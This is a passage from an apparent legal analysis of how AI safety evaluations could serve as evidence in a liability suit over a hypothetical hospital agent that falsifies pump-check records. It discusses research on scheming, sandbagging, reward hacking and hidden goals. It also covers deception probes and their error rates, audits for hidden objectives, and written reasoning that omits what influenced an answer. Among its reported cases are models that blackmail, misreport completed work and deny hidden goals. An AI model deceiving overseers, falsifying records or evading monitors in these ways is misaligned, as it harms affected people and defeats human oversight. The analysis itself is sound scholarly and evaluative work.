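A defence lawyer challenging test results would probably start with *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from UK AISI itself. It compares research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers had reported remarkable feats, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded and counted everything that his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

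Summerfield and colleagues argue that the evidence was too weak to support strong claims about scheming either way. They do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

One of their complaints is that the scenarios are contrived. In a well-known test, a model blackmailed an employee after reading about his affair, but the designers had closed off other ways of reaching its goal and put it under strong pressure. Such a test shows what a model can do, but is much weaker evidence of how often it would do it. The complaint barely applies to the pump-check replays, because the expert didn't invent the staff shortages. But the expert chose only understaffed days, and so must not apply the 3% rate to ordinary ones.

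Some tests do not measure what their designers say they measure. In a study of models that cheated at chess, the definition of a hack included moves that were merely unexpected and might just have been bad. In a study of models that hid their abilities, the researchers had told the models to underperform, so the result may only show that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also point out that what looks like deception may be an honest factual error, which is what the pump agent's developer would argue.

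The patient's expert can test the developer's explanation with a control condition where a mistake about a check wouldn't help close an order. For example, the expert could replay days when a technician did a check that the schedule had never assigned. An agent that confuses assigned checks with completed ones should often record such a check as missed, which leaves an order open. If the agent is instead trying to close orders, its mistakes should occur mostly where they close one. Without this control, 60 false entries fit either explanation.

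Some of the criticism applies less to newer work. In their replay study, Järviniemi and colleagues start from misconduct that nobody had staged, compare conditions and report counts. But they attribute "motivated reasoning" to the model, the kind of mentalistic language that Summerfield and colleagues think researchers use too freely. An expert witness can leave that phrase out and describe what the agent did.

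### Selective reporting

Summerfield and colleagues also object to anecdotes that lose their context as people repeat them. In 2023 many people heard that GPT-4 had tried to hire a worker and deceived him into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Fewer learned that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and done the browsing for the model.

A party can also mislead a court by selecting from accurate figures. UK AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122 (8%) covers every model in its July testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the figure for Mythos 5 alone at 9 runs in 43 (21%). A claimant suing over Mythos 5 should use the Mythos 5 figure, and a defendant who quoted only the figure for all models would mislead the jury.

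Outside reviews of a developer's tests may come with conditions. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in October 2026. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's disclosure of these terms makes the review more credible. A court can't know how many reviews a developer has vetoed unless a party asks in discovery.

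Experts for both sides can also be selective about which test results they present. In federal court, an expert who will testify has to disclose the facts and data they considered, which should include unfavourable runs. But the rules mostly protect the work of consultants who will not testify from disclosure. A lawyer could have a consultant try ten versions of a test and then ask the testifying expert to run only the most favourable one. The other side's best safeguard is to run its own variations and see whether the result holds.

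### AI graders

Researchers who test models thousands of times often use a model to classify the results. Järviniemi and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to classify the outputs of all the models they tested, including Opus 5. A cross-examining lawyer would ask how often Opus 5 misclassified outputs and whether it classified its own more favourably.

Even a small error rate can badly distort a comparison of rare events. Suppose an AI grader catches every false pump check but also wrongly flags 1% of the honest entries. It would report about 79 false entries with the harness as sold, when there were 60, and about 26 with the safer harness, when there were 6. The safer harness would appear to prevent two thirds of falsifications, although it really prevents nine tenths.

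False entries that the grader misses are harder to notice. If people check 300 entries that the grader marked honest and find no mistakes, it could still be wrong about up to about 1% of such entries, by the rule of three. In 2,000 orders, that is up to 20 false entries, more than three times as many as the expert found in the safer harness.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company used AI agents to help scan about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into outside systems during security tests. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, which staff discovered while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incidents of similar severity.

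Researchers can measure these errors. In a study of models that cheat in evaluations, UK AISI revised an AI monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It then ran the monitor on cheating that people had already identified by hand, to estimate how much the monitor missed. It reported its results as lower bounds. The institute has also published a statistical framework for judging how reliable AI graders are.

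The pump-check expert hardly needs an AI grader, because a simple program can compare each entry with the list of pumps that nobody checked and give the same answer every time. But somebody has to decide whether a vague reply to the supervisor was false. People should read the agent's messages to the supervisor, or at least enough of them to measure how often the AI grader disagrees with human readers.

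### Standards, peer review and acceptance

AI evaluations are fairly weak on these points. Tests for signs of misalignment are "still nascent", according to UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*. An international network of public testing bodies was still working on best practice when it met in Seoul in July 2026. Summerfield and colleagues found no sign of formal peer review for any of the main scheming studies they discussed.

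These problems need not rule out replay evidence, because replays do well under the *Kumho Tire* standard, under which courts look at how people in the field work outside court. OpenAI ran its automated reviewer on recorded runs after the Hugging Face break-in, and UK AISI chose replays to understand its own incident. The pump-check expert also claims much less than the researchers whom Summerfield and colleagues criticise. Counting entries for pumps that nobody checked does not require a theory of scheming, so the judge can admit the count even if the experts disagree about everything else.

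### Checks that would make a test hard to exclude

An expert who took the following steps would leave the developer with few arguments for exclusion:

- **Write the plan first.** The expert fixes the choice of days, the number of runs and the definition of a false entry before seeing any results, and gives the plan a date that others can verify.
- **Try the test on known cases.** A scripted agent that falsifies every unchecked pump should score 100%, and one that never does should score zero. UK AISI did something more ambitious when it evaluated ten methods of detecting models that underperform on purpose.
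- **Match the product.** The expert confirms that the model and its settings are those the hospital used.
- **Use many separate days.** The sample should include some fully staffed days, and the expert should calculate the intervals by day as well as by order.
- **Run the unchanged version alongside every change.** Otherwise a difference might come from something else, such as a new version of the software that runs the model.
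- **Hide the conditions from the people who check the results.** They should not know which harness produced an entry, and they should check some that the program or grader marked as honest.
- **Look for awareness of the test.** The expert counts the runs in which the agent mentioned a test or a simulation, checks whether it behaved differently in them, and compares the overall rate with the hospital's logs.
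- **Keep everything.** That includes failed and abandoned runs, and the files that the developer would need to repeat the experiment.

The last step puts some pressure on the developer, which has the model, computers and engineers to repeat the experiment in a few days. A judge may reasonably wonder why a developer that calls the method unreliable has not repeated the experiment.

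## Using the model's internal workings and written reasoning as evidence

Replays can show when the agent in the invented pump-check example falsifies records, but the developer can still say that the agent was confused on the day in question. The patient's expert may therefore want to examine what the model computed at that moment, or what it wrote while working.

As a model produces text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. These change with every word, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same after training. The pump agent's harness logged only text, but an expert with the right weights can recreate the activations by feeding that text back through the model. This avoids almost all the randomness of an ordinary replay because the log already fixes every word.

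### Finding information inside a model

A probe is a small classifier that an expert trains on a model's activations. The expert collects examples with known labels, such as honest and deceptive answers, records the activations for each, and fits a formula such as

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the text, and the fitting process sets the numbers w and b. The probe flags any answer that scores above a threshold.

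In the pump-check example, an expert might train a probe to tell from the model's activations whether a technician had checked a pump. If the probe indicated "unchecked" when the agent wrote "passed", that would count against the developer's claim of confusion, but it would not settle the matter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain some information, which later layers may never use. Similarly, a company may have a warning letter on file that the manager who made the decision never read. The probe may also have learned to recognise something that often accompanies missed checks, such as the staff messages typical of an understaffed day. To test the probe, the expert can train another of the same kind on random labels. If the second probe does nearly as well, the first probe's accuracy is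 not good evidence about the model.

A probe detects only what its maker labelled. A sparse autoencoder learns without labels to rebuild each set of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of "features". Researchers then name each feature by looking at the text that activates it. An expert could find, for example, that a feature researchers had linked to invented test results was active during the 40 false entries. But the names are the researchers' interpretations. Barez and colleagues also warn that finding a feature for confessing past faults in a retrained model would not prove that the model uses it.

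Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe activations in ordinary English. One modified copy of the model turns an activation into a description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Jurors would find the descriptions easy to follow and might trust them too much. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions from a similar system picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple probes classified the same activations better. A description can therefore identify an activation without conveying much about it.

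### Changing an internal state

Probes and features show correlations. To learn what produced an act, an expert has to change an internal state and see whether the behaviour changes. The expert can do this in several ways:

- **Steering** adds a direction v to the activations, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. The direction is often the average activation in one kind of situation minus the average in another.
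- **Removal** takes out whatever part of the activations lies along a probe's direction w, so that h becomes h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w.
- **Patching** copies part of the activations from one run into another.

If researchers alter a model's internal state while keeping the text the same, any systematic change in behaviour must come from the altered state. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a philosophical paper on whether a machine's reports about itself can be evidence, proposes a similar standard. Researchers would have to identify the state without relying on the reports it is meant to explain, then alter it while keeping the prompt fixed.

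Researchers have found a direction that separates requests a model refuses from requests it accepts, and adding or removing it strongly changes how often the model refuses. However, Barez and colleagues caution that such a change can affect several features at once, or work in one setting and fail in another. If removing a direction stopped the pump agent's false entries, the expert would have to show that the agent could still record genuine checks and that removing random directions did not also stop the false entries. If the false entries continued, that would prove little, because models often hold the same information in several places.

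An intervention may also support a narrower conclusion than it seems to. Anthropic steered a model towards and away from awareness of being tested, and the natural language descriptions of its internal state changed as expected. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that some internal state therefore tracks the difference between tests and real use, but this doesn't show that the descriptions of that state are accurate.

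The developer will also ask whether another competent analyst would have reached the same conclusion. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested this on circuits, which are maps of the parts of a model that carry out a task. The study applied one method to one model, GPT-2 small, using 15,840 combinations of settings drawn from published work. Of these, 7,561 produced a claim about how the model worked, and pairs of these claims differed 73.2% of the time. Standardising the most influential setting reduced this only to 59.4%.

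Some of the disagreement may be unavoidable. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation, and found that several fitted the same behaviour. An expert who offers a full account of how the pump agent "decided" to falsify records is therefore easy to challenge. The narrower claim that altering one internal state reduces false entries is much easier to defend, though the expert should still report what happens under other reasonable settings.

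### How accurate deception probes are

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published the best-known deception probe in 2025. They gave a model the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to deceive, and trained the probe to tell the resulting activations apart. They reported that, in a test where the model played deceptive characters, the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) rebuilt the probe and applied it after layer 22 of the open model Llama 3.3 70B.

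In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at UK AISI and could match the 96% only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The method was supposed to average the scores within each ordinary answer, then set a threshold that 1% of those answers would exceed. The code instead pooled the scores of individual words from all the answers. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. To find an error like this, the other side in a lawsuit would need the expert's code as well as the results.

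Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to hide something and deny it when asked. Some invented academic citations, for example, and others deliberately did badly in maths. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.50. The Apollo probe's median score fell from 0.85 on lies the researchers prompted to 0.52 on these trained lies. A new probe, which examined the activations as the model answered "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

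Four months later, the research group FAR.AI got much better results on some of the same types of hidden behaviour. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts and tested them on eight models that denied having hidden goals. One of these models steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company. The probe caught 94% of its false denials, with a false-alarm rate of 2–3%. Another model gave the same denial truthfully, so nobody could have distinguished the two from the text alone.

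The other results varied more. Hollinsworth and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer. Guessing scores 0.50. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight models, just over 0.80 for two, and 0.63 for one that underperformed in maths. The cloud-company model pursued its goal only when the system prompt said that the user was a business customer. When the prompt said the user was on the free tier, the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that setting. An expert witness who leaves out part of the original system prompt may therefore get a completely different result.

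A much simpler method did about as well across the eight models. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". Its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for one of the large probes. A judge could reasonably ask an expert why the more complicated method was necessary.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is the experiment closest to the pump-check example. It gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated apps, added pressures such as a conflicting order or a limit on searches, and used an AI judge to compare each agent's report with the record. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota, deleted no emails, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. The judge found deception in 24.8% of that model's decided runs and in none of Claude Opus 5's.

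Their probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, which sounds excellent, but its practical performance depended heavily on the threshold:

| Share of neutral turns that the probe flagged | Runs with false claims that it caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 |
| 2% | 21 of 37 |
| 5% | 37 of 37 |

The probe also used the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while that model processed transcripts of Gemini's work. The probe may be a useful monitor, but it can't show what happened inside Gemini. The pump-check expert should examine the hospital's own model rather than a substitute.

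These results differ partly because the researchers used "deception" to mean different behaviours. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for separate probes for particular types of deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, think the underlying problem is a shortage of examples that anyone can label with confidence. A model that says something false may be playing a role, following what it treats as an instruction, or repeating a habit from training. They compare the last possibility to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The dog may have learned that whining works without any idea what its owner believes.

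The patient's expert has to distinguish deception from honest error, though the claimant doesn't have to show anything as sophisticated as a plan to manipulate the supervisor's beliefs. The probe's training examples should therefore include both deception and honest error. A probe trained only on lies and true statements may just detect falsehood, and nobody in the case disputes that the statement was false.

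### Why most alarms can be false

A probe with impressive error rates can still be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose that a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive. In 100,000 answers, it would give these results:

| | Deceptive answers | Honest answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
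| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged answers, or about 9%, are deceptive. False alarms outnumber correct flags because honest answers are so much more common than deceptive ones. A lawyer who told the jury that a 1% false-alarm rate made a flagged answer 99% likely to be deceptive would be badly wrong.

That 9% applies to an answer about which nobody knows anything else. For a single disputed answer, the calculation should start from how likely deception was on the other evidence. The probe then multiplies the odds:

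odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (0.95 / 0.01)

| Probability of deception before the flag | Probability after the flag |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 99% |

In the pump-check example, both sides agree that the agent's answer to the supervisor was false, and the replays may already point towards deception. A juror could easily start with a 50% probability of deception instead of 0.1%, and a flag would then be powerful evidence.

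The calculation holds only if the false-alarm rate was measured on honest mistakes. If the probe flagged 20% of those, a flag would multiply the odds by 4.75 instead of 95, and a probability of 50% would rise only to 83%. Jurors could also count the same evidence twice if the probe mostly responds to wording they have already read. And if the expert ran the probe over thousands of the agent's messages and brought the flagged one to court, the rarity of deception would matter again.

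Published error rates can't always be used in the formula either. Zhang and colleagues counted false alarms per turn but successes per run, so dividing one by the other would give a meaningless number. A careful expert would report how often the probe flags this agent's deceptive answers and how often it flags its honest mistakes, counting both in the same way. The expert would leave the starting probability to the jury, because it depends on evidence outside the expert's field.

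### Searching for a hidden objective

An audit looks for an objective that nobody has yet identified. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit weaknesses in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. It then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four found it. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team had no access to the weights or the training data, which supports the patient's argument for obtaining both in discovery.

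The blind design makes this result more credible than most. But all four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective, so the exercise does not show how often a team would wrongly report one in a model that had none. A court would need to know that rate before relying on an audit alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing on a larger scale, using 56 models with 14 planted behaviours. An AI investigator could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best prompting tool. Tools that examined or changed activations did worse than the best prompting tools, but they sometimes helped. For example, a sparse autoencoder raised the success rate for one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation, from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 in 16.

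Steering models towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often produced false confessions of misalignment, which the investigator pursued. If a claimant's lawyer obtained a confession from the pump agent by steering it, the defence would probably cite this result to challenge the confession.

Audits are better at producing leads than proof, because an expert witness can't give a court ten guesses. The pump-check patient already has a specific theory and can test it by replay. An audit would be more useful to a claimant who had the model's weights but whose opponent had lost the training records.

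### What written reasoning can prove

The pump agent's log includes its written reasoning, the text it produced while working towards an answer. Suppose that it contains this invented passage:

> Two technicians are out. Forty orders are still open. I'll mark them complete so the shift can close.

Jurors would probably remember the model's written reasoning long after they had forgotten any error rate, because it is in plain English, dates from the moment of the false entries, and sounds like a confession. But the same model produced both the reasoning and the false record, so someone has to ask whether the reasoning reflects the computation that led to the entries.

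To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers often add a hint to the question. They check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reviews this work and reports that reasoning models rarely mention hints that influenced them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while demonstrably using one.

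A model's omissions from its written reasoning may follow a pattern. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the pump agent's reasoning had similar omissions, it might mention an obstacle, such as the missing technicians, but not the shortcut the agent took.

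The result may also be largely settled before the model writes its explanation. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* summarises work by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes applied before a model had written any reasoning predicted its use of hints as accurately as an AI monitor that read the whole text did.

Written reasoning is still useful evidence. In tests by Cooney and colleagues, an AI judge that read it detected trained lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, far better than any of the probes. The comparison favoured the judge because the researchers had kept only lies where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Smith and colleagues consider an explicit statement of deceptive intent a sound basis for labelling current models' behaviour, but they warn that future models may deceive without writing anything down. A plan that the agent wrote and then carried out is therefore fairly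 good evidence, but the absence of a plan from the log is only weak evidence in the developer's favour.

An expert can also test whether the passage affected what followed. Researchers have cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. The pump-check expert could delete the sentence about closing the shift and let the agent continue. If the agent made false entries in 70 of 100 runs with the sentence and 15 of 100 without it, the sentence helped cause them. This test needs no access to the model's activations, and jurors could follow it easily.

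Even then, the passage would not prove intent. Models learn from human writing to produce sentences that begin with "I'll", and the same words could come from a model treating the situation as fiction. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a test scenario about a secret agent, and its reply included stage directions about its own posture. The patient can avoid the problem by using the passage only to show what information the agent had and which steps it took.

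The rule against hearsay covers statements by people, so it probably would not keep the passage out. The developer would have a better argument under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Since the passage is part of the record of the incident, a judge would more likely admit it and tell jurors not to treat it as a human confession.

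The patient's lawyers should also ask in discovery whether the developer ever graded the model's written reasoning during training. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that leading developers have repeatedly applied training pressure to this reasoning by accident. A model trained that way may have learned to write reasoning that looks innocent, which would make a clean log even weaker evidence.

### Brain scans and *United States v. Semrau*

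Courts have already considered a machine that was supposed to detect lies from brain activity. Prosecutors accused Lorne Semrau, who owned two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes, of billing fraud. He wanted to call as a witness Steven Laken, whose company, Cephos, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to look for patterns associated with lying. Laken would have testified that the scans showed Semrau was generally truthful when he denied intending to defraud anyone. Laken's laboratory studies had put the tests' accuracy at 86% to 97%, according to Quimbee's *United States v. Semrau*.

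The trial court excluded the testimony, and the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld that decision under both Rule 702 and Rule 403 in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (Stranch, 2012). The main weakness was that nobody had established the method's error rate outside the laboratory, where people lie for their own reasons and have something to lose. Semrau had also taken the tests without telling the prosecutors. One early scan had indicated deception, which Laken attributed to fatigue before scanning him again.

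A month earlier, a Maryland judge had excluded similar evidence from a murder trial under the *Frye* test because scientists did not generally accept it, according to the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection*. Deception probes would probably also fail that test today.

The comparison with *Semrau* raises problems for anyone offering a probe as evidence. The Apollo probe did well on prompted lies but fell almost to chance on trained ones, and a similar gap between laboratory and real-life performance worried the court. A general finding that a model is truthful also reveals little about any one answer, just as Laken's results did not show which of Semrau's individual answers were true. Jurors might also defer to a machine labelled a lie detector, even though judging truthfulness is their job. A single accuracy figure is not enough for either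 method. *More on Semrau* (2012) praises the court for recognising that describing error takes two numbers, which for a probe are the share of lies it misses and the share of honest answers it wrongly flags as lies.

But an AI model differs from a defendant in ways that matter under Rule 702. An expert can run a copy of the pump agent thousands of times on days when the truth is known, and so measure the probe's error rate on the system in dispute. The developer can repeat every test on an identical copy. The agent doesn't get tired, and the expert can alter its internal state, which no one could ethically do to Semrau. The expert can also recreate the activations from the moment of the false entry, whereas Laken scanned Semrau years after the bills went out.

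These advantages make it possible to validate a probe, but somebody still has to do it. An expert who relied on the published accuracy of a probe developed on other models would be in much the same position as Laken. Day on Torts' *Use of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* quotes a passage in which Stranch accepted that the balance might change as the science advanced. A probe tested on the hospital's own agent, with honest mistakes as the comparison, would be a reasonable candidate for admission.

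### Internal evidence in the pump-check example

The patient's best use of internal evidence would be to have the expert alter the model's activations and measure how its behaviour changes. In an invented example, the expert uses days outside the main test to find a direction in the activations that separates moments when a work order is about to close from those when it is about to stay open. The expert then replays the 2,000 work orders with that direction removed. False entries fall from 60 to 12, and the agent still records genuine checks correctly. Removing a random direction instead, in ten separate replays, leaves between 55 and 64 false entries each time.

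The expert could then testify that an internal state linked to open orders contributed to the false entries. That would be strong evidence against the developer's explanation, because confusion should not depend much on whether an order is about to stay open. The experiment would not show that the agent wanted anything, or that the scoring rule had created the state. A judge who admitted the ordinary replays might admit it too, but the developer would have more to attack, including the choice of direction and the label the expert gave it.

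The patient's claim about the harness does not depend on why the agent made the false entries, so it doesn't need evidence from the model's internal workings or written reasoning. An expert who can prove that claim by replay would be wise to use the internal evidence only for the claim about the scoring rule, so that doubts about a newer method do not weaken the simpler claim.

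## Linking the design to the injury and answering the defences

The patient in the invented pump-check example could prove that the agent's design was defective and still lose, because the defect must also have caused the injury. The design must have produced the false entry, the false entry must have led to the overdose, and an overdose must be the kind of harm whose risk made the design defective. Lawyers call the first two requirements factual causation and the third proximate cause, or scope of liability. All figures below about the hospital, its agent and the patient are invented.

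### From the design to the false entry

Courts usually ask whether the injury would have happened but for the defect. In the expert's 2,000 replayed work orders, the agent made 60 false entries in the harness as sold and 6 in the harness that required a signature or a pump reading. At most 6 of the 60 would have happened anyway, so the safer harness would have prevented at least 54:

probability of prevention = (3.0% − 0.3%) / 3.0% = 90%

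The patient needs only to pass 50%, but the calculation depends on some assumptions.

The 90% chance of prevention applies to the patient's pump only if its false entry was typical, and the day of the injury was unusual, with 40 false entries out of 60. In all 6 failures of the safer harness, the agent attached an old reading, so the chance may have been lower than 90% if the patient's pump had an old reading on file. The agent could also have left the order open and still told the supervisor that every pump had passed, so the expert should count false answers as well as false entries.

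The probability is also subject to sampling error. If the orders were independent, it would lie between about 77% and 96%. But orders from the same day tend to go wrong together, so the true rate in the harness as sold could be as low as about 1%. If it were that low and the safer harness's true rate were 0.65%, the top of its interval, the probability would fall to 35%. That combination is unlikely, but the developer's expert would certainly mention it.

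The patient's expert could avoid much of this argument by replaying the day of the injury 100 times in each harness and counting how often the agent falsified the entry for this pump.

The 90% figure supports only the claim about the harness. For the claim about the scoring rule, the closest comparison is between copies of the model saved before and after reinforcement learning. If the earlier copy falsified 36 of the 2,000 orders and the later one 60, reinforcement learning would account for 40% of the later copy's false entries, and the scoring rule perhaps for less. The patient could lose the scoring-rule claim on causation alone, but needs only one of the two claims to succeed.

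### The doubling-of-risk rule and its critics

Courts have used the same arithmetic in cases about drugs and chemicals. When *Daubert* returned to the appeals court in 1995, the court required the families to show that the morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of limb defects. Suppose that 10 babies in 10,000 have a defect without the drug and 20 in 10,000 with it. Ten of those 20 would have had the defect anyway, so the chance that the drug caused any one case is 50%. If RR is the relative risk, meaning the risk with exposure divided by the risk without it,

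probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

This passes 50% when RR passes 2. In the pump-check replays RR is 10.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have long criticised this use of the formula. A study typically counts who fell ill by a certain date. If a chemical brings forward an illness that a worker would have developed later anyway, it has harmed the worker but may add nothing to the count. A relative risk below 2 therefore doesn't prove that the chemical probably did no harm. The rule also produces harsh results near the threshold. Nobody can recover damages at a relative risk of 1.9, where by the formula exposure caused about 47% of the exposed people's illnesses, but everybody can at 2.1, where it caused about 52%.

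An average also may not fit the person suing. In *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), the Supreme Court of Texas treated a doubled risk as useful evidence but also expected claimants to show that they resembled the people in the studies.

Replays avoid the worst problem in the toxic-injury cases, where exposed and unexposed people may differ in other ways, because the same model handles the same orders and only the harness changes. The criticism about timing still applies, though. A harness that merely delayed a false entry until the next morning would have spared this patient, because the nurse connected the pump that evening. The expert should therefore record when each false entry occurs, since a count alone would understate the safer harness's benefit.

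### From the false entry to the overdose

This link is probably the weakest in the patient's case. Nobody knows when the pump's worn part began to affect the flow, so the developer will argue that a technician who checked the pump that day might have found nothing wrong.

However, an honest record might have protected the patient without any check. With only one technician at work, the hospital might have set the unchecked pumps aside and used others, and then it would not matter when the part wore out. The result depends on what this hospital does with overdue pumps:

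| | Hospital sets the pump aside | Hospital checks it before use | Hospital uses it anyway | Chance that a check finds the wear | Chance that the safer harness prevents the injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious hospital | 50% | 30% | 20% | 60% | 61% |
| Cautious hospital, wear hard to detect | 50% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 50.4% |
| Less cautious hospital | 25% | 30% | 45% | 60% | 39% |

In the first row, the probability that an honest record prevents the injury is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 68%. The safer harness has a 90% chance of keeping the record honest, so the probability that it prevents the injury is about 61%. The patient's lawyers should therefore spend more effort questioning nurses about overdue pumps than arguing about the age of the worn part.

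Jurors will rarely multiply probabilities like this. A judge normally asks them one question, whether the defect caused the injury, and in California they decide whether it was a substantial factor in causing it. But the developer could use the calculation in a motion for summary judgment, to argue that even if each step is likely, all of them together are unlikely. The patient does not have to prove that the defect was the only cause, and the worn part and the staff shortage can be causes too.

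### Whether the injury fits the risk

In a standard teaching example, an adult hands a child a loaded gun, and the child drops it on someone's toe. The adult was careless because the gun might go off, so the broken toe falls outside the risk. Similarly, if the unchecked pump had delivered the right dose but slid off its stand and broken the patient's foot, that injury would fall outside the risk, even though the false record would partly explain why the pump was in the room. Hospitals check flow rates to prevent dosing errors, so an overdose from a pump that a record wrongly showed as safe falls within the risk.

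*Acting with AI* is more pessimistic about this link. If neither the developer nor the user can foresee how the harm comes about, proximate cause risks becoming a fiction that courts apply after the event. Anat Lior answers that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even if particular ones are not. The paper accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care, but not that it settles how to divide fault between several parties. That seems right, because the pump-check patient can show fairly easily that the harm was of a foreseeable kind, but most of the developer's defences are attempts to shift fault to someone else.

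### The defence that the system acted on its own

California has abolished this defence by statute. Under *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

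California's bar on the autonomy defence is narrow because the defendant keeps every other defence. It may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". In the pump-check case, if California law applied, the developer could not argue that the agent, rather than the company, was responsible. It could still argue that the agent was confused, that nobody could have foreseen 40 false entries, or that the hospital was mostly to blame. The hospital used the agent, so it could not rely on the agent's autonomy either.

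AB 316 probably changes less in design cases than elsewhere. A carmaker has never been able to escape liability by saying that the brakes failed by themselves, because that failure is what the claimant is complaining about. The law may matter more in negligence cases, where a company could otherwise argue that the agent's choice was an independent event that broke the chain of causation. The reference to a "person or entity" also helps claimants, because an AI agent is not a legal person and so cannot be assigned a share of the fault.

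Congress is considering a broader rule. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. On 4 December it was still a discussion draft, so no court can apply it. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions civil penalties and emergency powers but not private lawsuits. It also describes the bill as a floor that would leave states free to adopt stronger protections.

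A liability rule of this kind could make the pump-check case much simpler, since the patient is a third party and the developer did not intend the false entries. But the bill is about frontier AI, which may not include a hospital scheduling agent. The developer could also say that the agent acted on the hospital's records and not "against" the patient. Whether the rule applied would depend heavily on the bill's final wording. Representative Lori Trahan's separate CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, October 2026).

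### The defence of misuse, and *Benavides v. Tesla*

Misuse generally defeats a design claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Foreseeable misuse may still reduce what the maker pays, because most states let the jury divide fault by percentage.

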